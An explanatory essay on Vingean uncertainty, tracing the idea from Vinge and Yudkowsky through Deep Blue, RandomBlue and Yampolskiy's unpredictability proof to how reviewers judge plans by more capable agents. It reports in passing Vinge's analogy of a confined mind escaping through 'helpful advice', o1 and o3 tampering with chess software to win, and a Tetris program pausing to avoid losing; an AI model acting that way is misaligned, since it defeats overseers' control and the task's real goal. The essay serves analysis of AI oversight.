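# Vingean uncertainty: predicting what a smarter agent will achieve without predicting what it will do

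## Where the idea came from and the words it needs

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being less sure than usual of what a more capable agent will do, but more sure of the eventual outcome of its actions. A chess novice playing a champion is in this state at every move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, named it after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist who encountered the problem while trying to write a story.

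Vingean uncertainty matters most to people who must approve or reject a plan made by someone or something more capable than they are. The plan might be a surgeon's proposal to a patient, an engineering firm's design before a town council, or the output of a machine. The planner is the plan's maker, and the reviewer is the person or committee that must decide on it. The reviewer would not have thought of the plan and may not follow every step. The reviewer can inspect the plan itself for reasons to think it will work, which is output evaluation, or rely on the planner wanting what the reviewer wants, which is trust in goals. Trust in goals is narrower than trust in general, since a planner can want the right thing and be mistaken, or be able and truthful and want the wrong thing. The central question is whether a reviewer can judge such a plan at all or can only trust the planner's goals.

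### The story nobody could write

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge's story about a chimpanzee with an artificially amplified mind. Vinge thought the important sequel would be about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. He once tried a similar story, and John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent back a rejection that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told this anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and the passage now opens the entry *Vinge's Law* in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI.

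Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added an option that Campbell had never mentioned to him, the senile superman, which an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had used. These devices spare the author from producing the superior thoughts. But Vinge believed that the problem also applied outside fiction. He had extended a technology in a straight line and reached a point beyond which he could not extrapolate. He wrote that Mark Twain could have foreseen television but a dog never could, and that the world will "pass beyond our understanding" once minds greater than ours exist.

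Six years before "Bookworm, Run!" appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, and may do so too fast for people to criticize those strategies in time.

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk given at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if this intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers, he suggested, were perhaps the first to feel the effect, as "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires might once have seemed to them to belong to a post-human age, and now even interplanetary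 ones did.

Vinge still speculated about what lay beyond the limit he had placed on prediction. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running faster, from strong superhumanity, a qualitatively better mind, and he doubted that a thousand years of high-speed dog thought would produce one human insight. He then offered what he called best guesses about the strong kind, such as that these minds would communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech or writing.

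The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge disagreed in his essay. Imagine, he wrote, that you are locked in your home with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you. Over some years of your own time, you would surely hit on "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Vinge predicts the escape without specifying the advice, which is the pattern of belief later named after him. The argument is only an analogy, and it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that we can know nothing about a superior mind.

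### Is the far side of the wall unknowable?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson published a collection of comments on Vinge's Singularity, and several contributors criticized the claim that we can't know what lies beyond it. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for other people. He also argued that Vinge could not really believe the claim, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what came afterwards.

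The physicist Michael Nielsen gave the most careful reply. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and asked what makes something predictable. Certainty is too high a standard. Nobody could be certain before the vote that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the American presidential election, but the available information made it very probable. On Nielsen's account, a prediction is useful if it shows that some futures are more likely than others. By that standard, he found it "ridiculous to claim that we can't make useful predictions" about a world dominated by AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes this remark in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), where he reviews the dispute.

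Nielsen made predictions by ruling out possibilities. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. There is no evidence that anyone can, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible for every agent, however clever. Nielsen also pointed to limits that people already have the means to find. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. So a weaker mind can sometimes discover what a stronger one will never do. Nielsen was much less confident about predicting social, political and economic institutions, which people forecast badly even now.

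In the same collection, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that someone who fully accepted Vinge's claim would have no reason to try to steer the transition, because no present action would have foreseeable effects after it. He proposed basing predictions on the values of very capable minds instead, because such minds will be able to shape the world to their values, and whoever learns those values learns roughly where the world is heading. But he cautioned that even when the values are known, it may be very hard to work out which physical arrangement would maximise them.

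Nielsen's exclusions hold whatever the agent wants, but they rule out only what physics forbids. A reviewer could use them to reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine, but not to choose between two designs that could both be built. Bostrom's approach allows more detailed predictions, but they are only as good as our knowledge of the agent's values.

Yudkowsky also wrote for Hanson's collection, and at that time he agreed more with Vinge than with Vinge's critics. He answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", the Zen reply that refuses the question. By 2007 he was separating Vinge's thesis into a core claim and a strong claim, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation he had helped to found (MIRI, 2007). The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and so produce a future stranger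 than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The argument for it generalises from chess, where you must play at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

The strong claim starts from the premise that we can't predict a smarter agent's particular moves and concludes that we can't predict anything about what will happen. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can fully accept the premise and still know who is going to win.

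### Law, Principle and uncertainty

Yudkowsky wrote about that gap in two blog posts in October 2008. His examples were a chess game against the world champion Garry Kasparov and a ride to the airport from a friend who knows the roads. In both, the outcome is easier to predict than the steps. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's description of this as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The terms came later, in a group of linked Arbital entries from around 2015. Readers often confuse three of the terms because they are so similar.

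Vinge's Law, in Yudkowsky's wording, is that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who really knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too. Arbital lists ways authors can bend this rule a little. They can plant the materials for a solution in earlier chapters, while the character has to improvise. They can pick only puzzles that the character is able to solve. And they can decree that an idea that sounds brilliant actually works, though in real life such ideas often fail. Larry Niven, another science-fiction writer, observed that a character can solve in seconds what took the author months, so speed is easier to fake than depth. A reviewer can't use these tricks, because they all depend on the author's control of the world in which the plan will run. An author who decrees that an idea works also doesn't have to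 judge whether it would, as a reviewer must.

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the Principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In those domains, a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent agent's exact moves, because anyone who could do so could copy the moves and play as well. A novice can still think one move more likely than another, and Yampolskiy, who defends a strong version of the Principle, accepts that forecasts may do better than chance.

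The idea is restricted to complicated domains. Wiener had already distinguished these from simple ones in 1960, contrasting chess and draughts, where no player has a complete theory, with noughts and crosses, where a player can consider every possibility. Yudkowsky's term for a complicated domain is a rich domain. According to the entry *rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that we cannot search it for all the best strategies and its known workings do not let us easily place absolute bounds on what might happen or what an agent might achieve there. Nielsen's method supplies such bounds by using the laws of physics to exclude outcomes, but in a rich domain those bounds do not settle the matter at hand. The same entry ranks noughts and crosses in the real world as richer than the abstract game of go, because a player in the real world can act on more than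 the board.

Vingean uncertainty is a state of belief with two halves. As an observer grows more confident in a chess program's power, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. The Principle covers only the first half. Someone who knows only the Principle will conclude, in line with the strong form of Vinge's thesis, that nothing about a smarter mind can be predicted. Yudkowsky's definition explicitly rejects the idea that we are "epistemically helpless" before such minds. The confusion comes partly from Arbital, whose entry on the Law describes the Principle as including both halves, while its entry on the Principle separates them.

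To predict what a smarter agent will achieve, an observer needs grounds for thinking it capable and must also know its goal. The rules of chess define the goal, but a written plan usually doesn't make clear what the agent that wrote it is trying to achieve.

### Expected value and logical omniscience

Two ideas from the theory of rational choice lie underneath all this. The first is that of an agent which chooses by expected results. Such an agent considers the actions open to it, estimates how probable each outcome would be under each action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

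EV(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × V(outcome)

A farmer can plant wheat, for a certain profit of 100, or a riskier crop that earns 300 half the time and nothing otherwise. The riskier crop has an expected profit of 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a farmer who cares only about average profit plants it. A neighbour who knows these figures can predict that choice, while one who knows only that the farmer wants profit and is good at getting it can't predict the crop but can reasonably expect the farm to be profitable over the years.

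The second neighbour knows the V in the formula but not the P, and may not have a full list of the actions. Deep Blue's programmers were in much the same position. They had written the criterion by which the machine chose, so they knew it would steer towards won games, but they could not predict what its search would find.

Yet the programmers knew the rules of chess and the program's code, which together determine the move it makes from a given position. The second idea, logical omniscience, is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Textbook probability theory makes this assumption, but no real reasoner satisfies it. Anyone who has learned to multiply knows enough to work out whether 8,633 is a prime number, but most people will need a while to discover that it is 89 × 97. Until they do, they are uncertain about something that follows from what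 they already know.

Logical omniscience would not supply missing facts. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses a separate term, strong uncontainability, for a planner that can win by using facts its observers lack, in ways they could not recognise beforehand as successful. But in a game like chess, where both sides see the whole board and know all the rules, the novice's ignorance is almost entirely logical. A logically omniscient observer's beliefs about the individual moves would together imply a belief about how the game ends. Real observers cannot work this out. They judge the next move and the result separately, on different evidence, so they can be unsure of the move but confident of the result.

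## Why a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one's exact choices

The first half of Vingean uncertainty, being unsure of a capable agent's next choice, rests on an argument about copying. Arbital gives the argument for Deep Blue, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an observer could always say where Deep Blue will move, the observer could play those moves.
2. Anyone who played those moves would be as strong as Deep Blue.
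3. The observer is not as strong as Deep Blue.
4. So the observer cannot always say where Deep Blue will move.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to reject one of them. In chess, the premise that the observer could play the moves is hard to deny, because moving a piece takes no skill. A novice who received a champion's moves by telephone would play as well as the champion without understanding the moves. In other activities, such as diving, a spectator may know exactly which dive a diver will attempt and still be unable to perform it. The argument is therefore about choices, and it is strongest where anyone who knows a choice can carry it out.

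The evidence that Deep Blue was strong comes mainly from May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Because that margin is narrow, the match is only weak evidence that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov, though it is overwhelming evidence that Deep Blue was better than a novice.

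The same reasoning explains why even Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, they had to give up that ability when they made a program that could outplay them.

### What the argument leaves open

The copying argument fails in noughts and crosses because it assumes that the observer is weaker than the machine. A person who knows the basic strategies already plays perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against that person, as Yudkowsky points out. The person may still guess the machine's move wrongly when several moves are equally good, but not because the machine is more skilled.

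Nobody in 1997 could play perfect chess. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, called it "still an elusive goal" for both players. In the second game, Kasparov resigned a position that he could have drawn by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opponent cannot escape. Deep Blue had allowed the draw by mistake, and its search did not reach far enough to find it. Chess enthusiasts on the internet, who could study the position for as long as they liked, found the draw soon afterwards.

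Arbital limits its claim to prediction "without machine aid", and one reader objected in a comment that a person could run Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second and normally took three minutes over a move, or 36 billion positions. A person who worked through one position every second, day and night, would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move.

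The reader also concluded from this that Deep Blue might be faster than people without being more intelligent. That depends on how one defines intelligence, but the copying argument holds either way. Someone who finished the calculation would know the move and could play it, so that person would be as strong as Deep Blue in a game without clocks. But the argument is about what an observer can predict unaided and in the time available. A reviewer with a deadline has those limits whether the planner thinks more deeply or only faster.

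The argument also rules out only perfect prediction. When a king is in check and has one legal reply, a beginner can predict the champion's move with certainty. Many other moves are nearly as obvious, and researchers find that people's choices often match a chess engine's. But an observer who predicts most single moves correctly will probably still get some moves in a game wrong. If each guess were correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the observer would get all of a 40-move sequence right with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%.

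The few wrong guesses may come at the moves that matter most. In the second game, Kasparov was sure he knew how computers play, and he could not understand how Deep Blue had found a quiet bishop move when it could have won material with its queen. He suggested that a person had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue first rated the queen move best, then found that it would give Kasparov too much in return, and spent about 15 minutes settling on the bishop move. Someone who expected a typical computer move would have predicted Deep Blue's first choice instead of the move it played.

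Kasparov lost the final game in 19 moves after allowing a well-known knight sacrifice. He later said he had expected a machine not to give up a knight without a concrete gain. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, thought it more likely that he had played two moves in the wrong order. If Kasparov's account is right, he lost the game and the match because of one wrong prediction about the machine.

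### Rich domains

Chess is complicated enough for the copying argument to work, but most plans deal with something messier than chess. Yudkowsky's notion of a rich domain covers both. A domain is rich if we can't search it fully and can't easily bound what might happen in it.

Yudkowsky orders seven examples from least to most rich: logical noughts and crosses, logical chess, logical go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the internet and the real world. "Logical" here means the abstract game, which consists only of legal moves. We can search logical noughts and crosses completely, but not logical chess or logical go. The rules of chess and go still put firm bounds on what any player can do. For example, a bishop that starts on a white square can never move to a black one.

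Even noughts and crosses loses those bounds when it is played in the real world. The real world includes the brain and the internet, which have many more interacting parts than a game, and people understand many of those interactions poorly. The spectrum only ranks the examples and doesn't measure how far apart they are.

The copying argument needs only the condition about search. It works in logical chess, where an observer can't find the best moves but knows exactly what the pieces can do. The condition about bounds determines whether an agent might achieve something the observer assumed was impossible.

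Yudkowsky holds that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world interact with many others. Someone who wants to win a physical game of chess can play good moves, but they can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, switch pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. He also mentions an evolutionary algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) that turned transistors into a radio to produce a clock circuit.

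*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a more recent example from chess. OpenAI's models o1 and o3, when told to win against a chess program, tampered with the game's software once they could not win by ordinary play. A forecast that considered only legal moves would have missed this. The case supports the claim that a real game offers more options than its rules describe. It doesn't show how often an agent will find options that no observer has considered, because people had long known that one can cheat at chess.

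For practical purposes, Yudkowsky replaces "almost all" with a number. He says we should assign a probability of at least one in three to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable, meaning that it has options we would not think of. He makes an exception for a machine whose options are no more complicated than those of a device that reports whether statements are provable from the standard axioms of set theory. He does not derive the one-in-three figure from data.

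Some real settings also limit an agent's options. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing a modern chess program. The novice can't imagine every move the program might make, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. Richness therefore depends on what the agent can affect as well as on where it is. Some questions about the physical world also have well-supported answers. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry precisely.

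So a plan can belong to a rich domain even if parts of it do not. The effects of a new bridge on a town's trade are hard to bound, but an engineer can calculate whether a beam will carry a given load. A reviewer can accept that the real world is rich and still treat some questions about the bridge as more settled than others.

### Unpredictable for other reasons

An agent can be unpredictable without being stronger than its observer, because several things besides greater strength can prevent an observer from predicting a choice.

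Randomness can also make moves unpredictable. Nobody can predict which legal move a die will select, yet a player who relies on the die will lose to almost anyone. The explainer *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes a less obvious case, an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable to you. You might be as unsure of this opponent's next move as of a champion's. But you would have no reason to expect the moves to turn out surprisingly good, so you would also be unsure of the result.

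A fault can look like a deep move to an observer. By some accounts, Deep Blue's 44th move in the first game of its 1997 match came from a bug. The program could not settle on a desirable move and fell back on a fail-safe. If so, a spectator who took every strange move as a sign of depth would have been wrong about this one.

Missing information can also make an agent's exact choices hard to predict. In Yudkowsky's airport example, from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the friend at the wheel need not be smarter than the passenger, and a map would remove most of the uncertainty about the turns. A commenter on the post offered a simpler example. A thermostat is not smarter than the person who sets it to 20°C, but that person can't say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room.

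Some games hide information from the players. In reconnaissance blind chess, players cannot see the opponent's pieces and may inspect only a small part of the board each turn. In one recorded game, a player could infer only that the enemy queen stood on one of 25 squares, and on the next turn the queen captured that player's king. In other games, the best strategy is to act randomly. The safest way to play rock, paper, scissors is to choose among the three options at random, with equal probability. No one can reliably predict the choices of a player who does this, not even an equally skilled player who knows the strategy.

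An agent may also be less capable than the observer but search among options that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Grey and Segerie mention a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before losing, so that it never lost. People find this funny because it is unexpected, but the program had much less general ability than its programmer.

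The copying argument does not apply to a weaker program, because there is no contradiction in predicting all its choices and so being able to play as badly as it does. Its choices are surprising because of where it searched. A strange plan is therefore poor evidence that its maker is brilliant, since chance, a fault, private information or an odd search method could each have produced it.

### Yampolskiy's proof

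Yampolskiy's 2019 paper extends the copying argument from chess to any superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He uses "unpredictability" to mean our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take, even when we know its ultimate goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

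Yampolskiy's argument has the same steps as the Deep Blue argument, but it covers decisions of every kind, and its premise that the observer is weaker comes from a definition instead of evidence from games. He also says explicitly that knowing the system's goals would not help. This is right about exact actions, because everyone who watched Deep Blue knew it was trying to win, and that knowledge did not let them predict its exact moves.

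The new premise is a definition, so it doesn't establish whether any particular machine is a superintelligence. To apply the proof to a real system, someone must still show that the system is smarter than any person, using the kind of evidence that the chess match supplied for Deep Blue.

The proof also depends on the inference that a person who makes the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is. The inference is sound if intelligence is only the quality of a person's decisions. If intelligence also includes how someone reaches those decisions, a person who looked up the answers in a table or consulted a second copy of the machine would decide as well as the superintelligence without being as smart. The proof therefore needs the restriction that Arbital places on the chess version, that the predictor works without such help. It also assumes that the person could carry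 out the decisions and would have the predictions in time to use them.

The most important limit of Yampolskiy's proof is that the contradiction arises only if a person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person could often predict its moves in noughts and crosses, but matching it at one easy task does not make the person as smart as it is overall. Yampolskiy therefore proves that the person will fail to predict at least some decisions, but not that they will fail to predict most of them, or that the ones they miss will be the dangerous ones.

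Forecasts can still beat chance, and Yampolskiy proposes measuring how far they fall short by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. For a single chess move this takes a simple form. Once the observer has seen the move, its probability is 1, so the surprise depends only on the probability p that the observer gave it beforehand:

surprise = log₂(1/p) bits

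A move that the observer gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise. If a beginner considers each of 30 legal moves equally likely, any move carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits.

The beginner's case counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between predictor and predicted, because the beginner's surprise is 4.9 bits whether the move comes from a champion, a club player or a die. A more knowledgeable observer makes more precise guesses, but may make the same ones for very different opponents. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases he can only look for the best move himself. Surprise at single moves is therefore an unreliable guide to an opponent's strength.

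The paper also compares unpredictability with two results about computer programs. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. Neither depends on the program being smarter than the observer. A very simple program can be irreducible, and Rice's theorem does not rule out predicting what a particular program will do. Both are further reasons why behaviour can be hard to predict, but they do not strengthen the copying argument.

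Yampolskiy's proof is not enough to support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A person who cannot predict a system's next action might still be able to show that every action open to it falls within safe limits, as the novice can with a chess program that has no way to tip over the board. Yampolskiy also cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004), who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one ignores the small-scale detail. He thinks that people can still make AI safer, because some predictions remain possible.

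### How a survey of AI risk uses the idea

Grey and Segerie's survey, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why it is hard to write concrete stories about a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want. Suppose an amateur has beaten all their friends with a new chess opening and wants to bet their life savings on a match against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Everyone can see that the bet is a bad idea, even though nobody can tell the amateur which moves Carlsen will use to refute the opening. Grey and Segerie argue that people who warn about advanced AI likewise can't specify what the system would do, and that any detailed scenario they invent may sound like science fiction.

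The survey also has a section called "Unpredictability", which covers experts' failure to foresee how fast AI would improve. In 2021 professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. The forecasters misjudged how capable future models would be, whereas Vingean uncertainty concerns the choices of an agent that the observer already believes to be more capable.

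The chess comparison with Carlsen shows that a warning can be meaningful without giving an exact sequence of events. But the warning to the amateur is convincing because Carlsen has a long record of beating strong players and plainly intends to win. A warning about an AI system needs separate evidence that the system is that capable and has the goal in question, and the difficulty of predicting its moves is not evidence of either.

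## Why the result can be predicted when the choices cannot

A novice who cannot guess Garry Kasparov's moves may still believe that Kasparov is a brilliant chess player. A belief about the world should lead a person to expect some things and not others. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that believing in Kasparov's brilliance does not help him guess a single move, and he wonders whether the belief is any different from total ignorance.

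Yudkowsky makes the problem harder by imagining a game between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He would guess the same next move for both players, so his belief that Kasparov is better can only affect how he expects the game to end. Every finished game is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, if we count resignation as a move that leads to a lost position. The better Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win. Someone who thought the players equal might give that result a probability of 0.3, while someone who thought Kasparov far stronger might give it 0.8.

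The forecast is vague because an enormous number of final positions count as wins for Kasparov. It still rules out an enormous number of others, so it can turn out wrong. If Mr. G won ten games in a row, anyone who had thought Kasparov the better player would have to reconsider.

### What the passenger has to know

Yudkowsky's other case, the ride to the airport with a local friend, involves no opponent. Before he got into the car, the passenger was confident that they would reach the airport, and he would have been just as confident if the friend had lived across town and taken a different route.

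People usually predict things in one of two ways. They can start from the present and work forward step by step, or they can use a formula that skips the steps. Suppose a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. After 100 minutes it will show heads, because 100 is even, and the same rule gives its face after 37 minutes. The passenger's method is unlike either of these. It gives the destination but none of the turns, and it works without the starting point. According to Yudkowsky, the passenger needs to know three things about the friend:

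1. The friend wants the passenger to catch the flight.
2. The friend plans well enough to get there.
3. The friend knows the city well enough to find the way.

The forecast can fail if any of these assumptions is false. A friend who wanted the passenger to stay could use the same skill to make them miss the flight, a well-meaning friend might be bad at planning a journey, and an excellent driver who moved to the city yesterday might get lost.

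A passenger who doesn't know a single street can still know that the friend knows the city. Yudkowsky calls the friend's knowledge of the city an extremely abstract property, a relation between the friend and the city. A town council can use this kind of knowledge when it reviews an engineering firm's design. It can find out that the firm has built successfully on the same type of soil, even if nobody on the council understands soil.

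In chess all three are easy to establish. The rules fix what counts as winning, a player's record shows ability, and both players can see the whole board. The ability doesn't have to be perfect. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish, a leading chess program, judges to be winning, although it can beat any human. A reviewer of a written plan has to find separate evidence for each of the three, because evidence for one may not help with the others. For example, a firm's long record of finished bridges shows that it can build, but not whether it cares about the town's budget.

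### Thermostats and pinballs

The commenter who compared Yudkowsky's friend to a thermostat also made a broader objection, that knowing the result without knowing the actions isn't strange because *Belief in Intelligence* describes what every control system does. A control system keeps adjusting its actions to hold something at a target. Its actions depend on circumstances that nobody can foresee, but the result stays the same because the system takes whatever action will produce it. The commenter saw Kasparov and the driver as further examples. We know exactly how a thermostat works and almost nothing about how Kasparov chooses his moves, but the commenter called this "merely ignorance, not mysteriousness". We can predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary master because his record shows that he can.

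Another commenter answered that this was Yudkowsky's own point. Yudkowsky had written that "intelligence" was too narrow a word for such cases, and he preferred "optimization process", which also covers natural selection. The passenger's three requirements fit the thermostat as well. It has a target of 20°C, and it needs a heater strong enough for the house and a sensor that reads the temperature of the right room. So the objector is right that people can forecast results from goals even when no intelligence is involved.

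But predicting a thermostat differs from predicting Kasparov. The thermostat's owner can say whether the heating is on once they know the room's temperature, while a novice who can see the whole board and knows every rule still can't say where Kasparov will move. If the heating comes on unexpectedly, the owner learns that the room has got colder, whereas a novice surprised by one of Kasparov's moves learns that the move is probably better than it looks.

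A third commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether this makes gravity a genius. The best reply imagined a simpler machine, in which the ball falls left or right at each of a series of junctions. Someone who knew the probabilities at every junction could prove from them alone that the ball would reach the bottom. But someone who knew the probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves could not show that he will win without also knowing that he is trying to.

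The reply suggests that we can tell the two kinds of case apart by replacing each choice with a random one, drawn with the same probabilities, and checking whether the forecast of the result still holds. The pinball still reaches the hole. A driver who chose each turn by rolling dice, using the passenger's own probabilities, would almost certainly miss the airport. A thermostat that ran the heating for the right share of the day, but at random times, would leave the house too cold on some days and too hot on others. The result therefore depends on the agent's choices in the car and the house, but not in the pinball machine.

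### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital carries out this replacement for chess. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you assign a probability to every legal move. You don't need to be good at chess for these probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that moves you rate at 5% happen about 5% of the time. If there are 20 legal moves, for example, you can give each one 5%.

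Now suppose you play against a second program, RandomBlue. At each turn, it picks a move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If you think there is a 30% chance that Deep Blue will move its bishop to a certain square, RandomBlue makes that move with 30% probability.

Your forecasts of the next move are therefore identical for the two programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue is weak because it picks moves using your probabilities, which reflect your mistakes about which moves are good. Suppose that at each turn you give a total probability of 5% to moves that are really blunders. RandomBlue then has a chance of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of playing 40 moves without a blunder. Deep Blue detects most of those blunders and avoids them.

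You also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad one, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move in the same position, you expect to do worse than before. Yampolskiy opens his paper by quoting Yudkowsky on this contrast between the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence and the noise of a random number generator.

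Deep Blue plays the move it estimates to be best, so when it makes an unexpected rook move, you learn that it rated that move above every alternative. The bishop move you favoured may be worse than you thought, but if that were your only mistake, Deep Blue would probably have played your second favourite. The rook move is therefore almost certainly better than you had estimated. You end up revising your estimates of the moves Deep Blue rejected as well as the one it made.

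Arbital adds that you can hold these different beliefs about the two programs only because you are not logically omniscient, meaning that you don't know everything that follows from what you already believe. The moves in a chess game determine who wins. If you could follow every possible game to its end, you could calculate the probability of each game by multiplying your probabilities for its moves, including your own likely replies. You could then add up the probabilities of all the games you lose to get the program's chance of beating you. Since your probabilities for the moves are the same for both programs, you would have to give them the same chance.

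No person can do this sum, because with about 35 legal moves at each turn and 40 turns for each player, the number of possible games has more than 120 digits. A reasoner who could do it would also know Deep Blue's program and all its consequences, and so would assign a probability of 1 to the move Deep Blue was going to make. RandomBlue would then draw that move every time and play exactly as well as Deep Blue.

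Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give a similar explanation in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games that no player, including Stockfish, fully knows. A better player knows more about this structure. So when a better player surprises you, you learn that you had missed some consequence of the rules, and you change your forecast of the result.

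Outside chess, a lack of facts can have the same effect. Someone who watches the owner of a safe dial a four-digit combination, without knowing it, would give each digit a probability of one tenth, as they would for a machine dialing at random. Yet they would be nearly certain that the owner will open the safe, while the machine has one chance in 10,000. Even a logically omniscient observer could not predict the digits, because nobody can work out the combination by reasoning. Arbital's explanation is therefore right for chess, where the rules and the board contain everything that decides the game. The airport passenger is more like the person watching the safe, and mostly lacks a map. A reviewer of a real plan usually lacks both facts and the time to work out what the known facts imply.

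### The same effect with two plans

A small example shows how much the choice of a plan can tell a reviewer. Suppose a town council wants to keep the town centre dry in the next flood. Plan A would raise the river wall, and the council thinks it would work with a probability of 0.6. Plan B would lower a stretch of the bank upstream, which looks like a poor idea. The council thinks it 90% likely that the ground is unsuitable, in which case plan B would work with a probability of only 0.2. But it thinks there is a 10% chance that the ground is suitable, in which case plan B would work with a probability of 0.95. Judging plan B by itself, the council gets

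0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

and would choose plan A.

Now suppose the council hires an able planner who shares its aim and can tell what the ground is like. This planner picks plan B only if the ground is suitable, so the council expects plan A with a probability of 0.9 and plan B with a probability of 0.1. Before it hears the choice, the council's forecast that the chosen plan will work is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635

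This is higher than the council's forecast for either plan alone, even though the council doesn't know which one the planner will pick. If the planner picks plan B, the forecast rises to 0.95, because the choice shows that the ground is suitable. If the planner picks plan A, the forecast falls slightly, to 0.6.

If someone instead picked plan B at random a tenth of the time, the council's forecast of the choice would be the same, but the choice would carry no information about the ground. The forecast of the result would be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.275, or about 0.57, before the choice, and would fall to 0.275 if plan B came up.

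| Who chooses | Probability of choosing plan B | Forecast of success before the choice | Forecast of success after plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able planner with the council's aim | 0.1 | 0.635 | 0.95 |
| Random chooser | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.275 |

The documents for plan B are the same in both cases. The difference between 0.275 and 0.95 comes entirely from what the council believes about the person who chose it. If the council believed that the planner wanted the town to flood, the same choice would be evidence against the plan.

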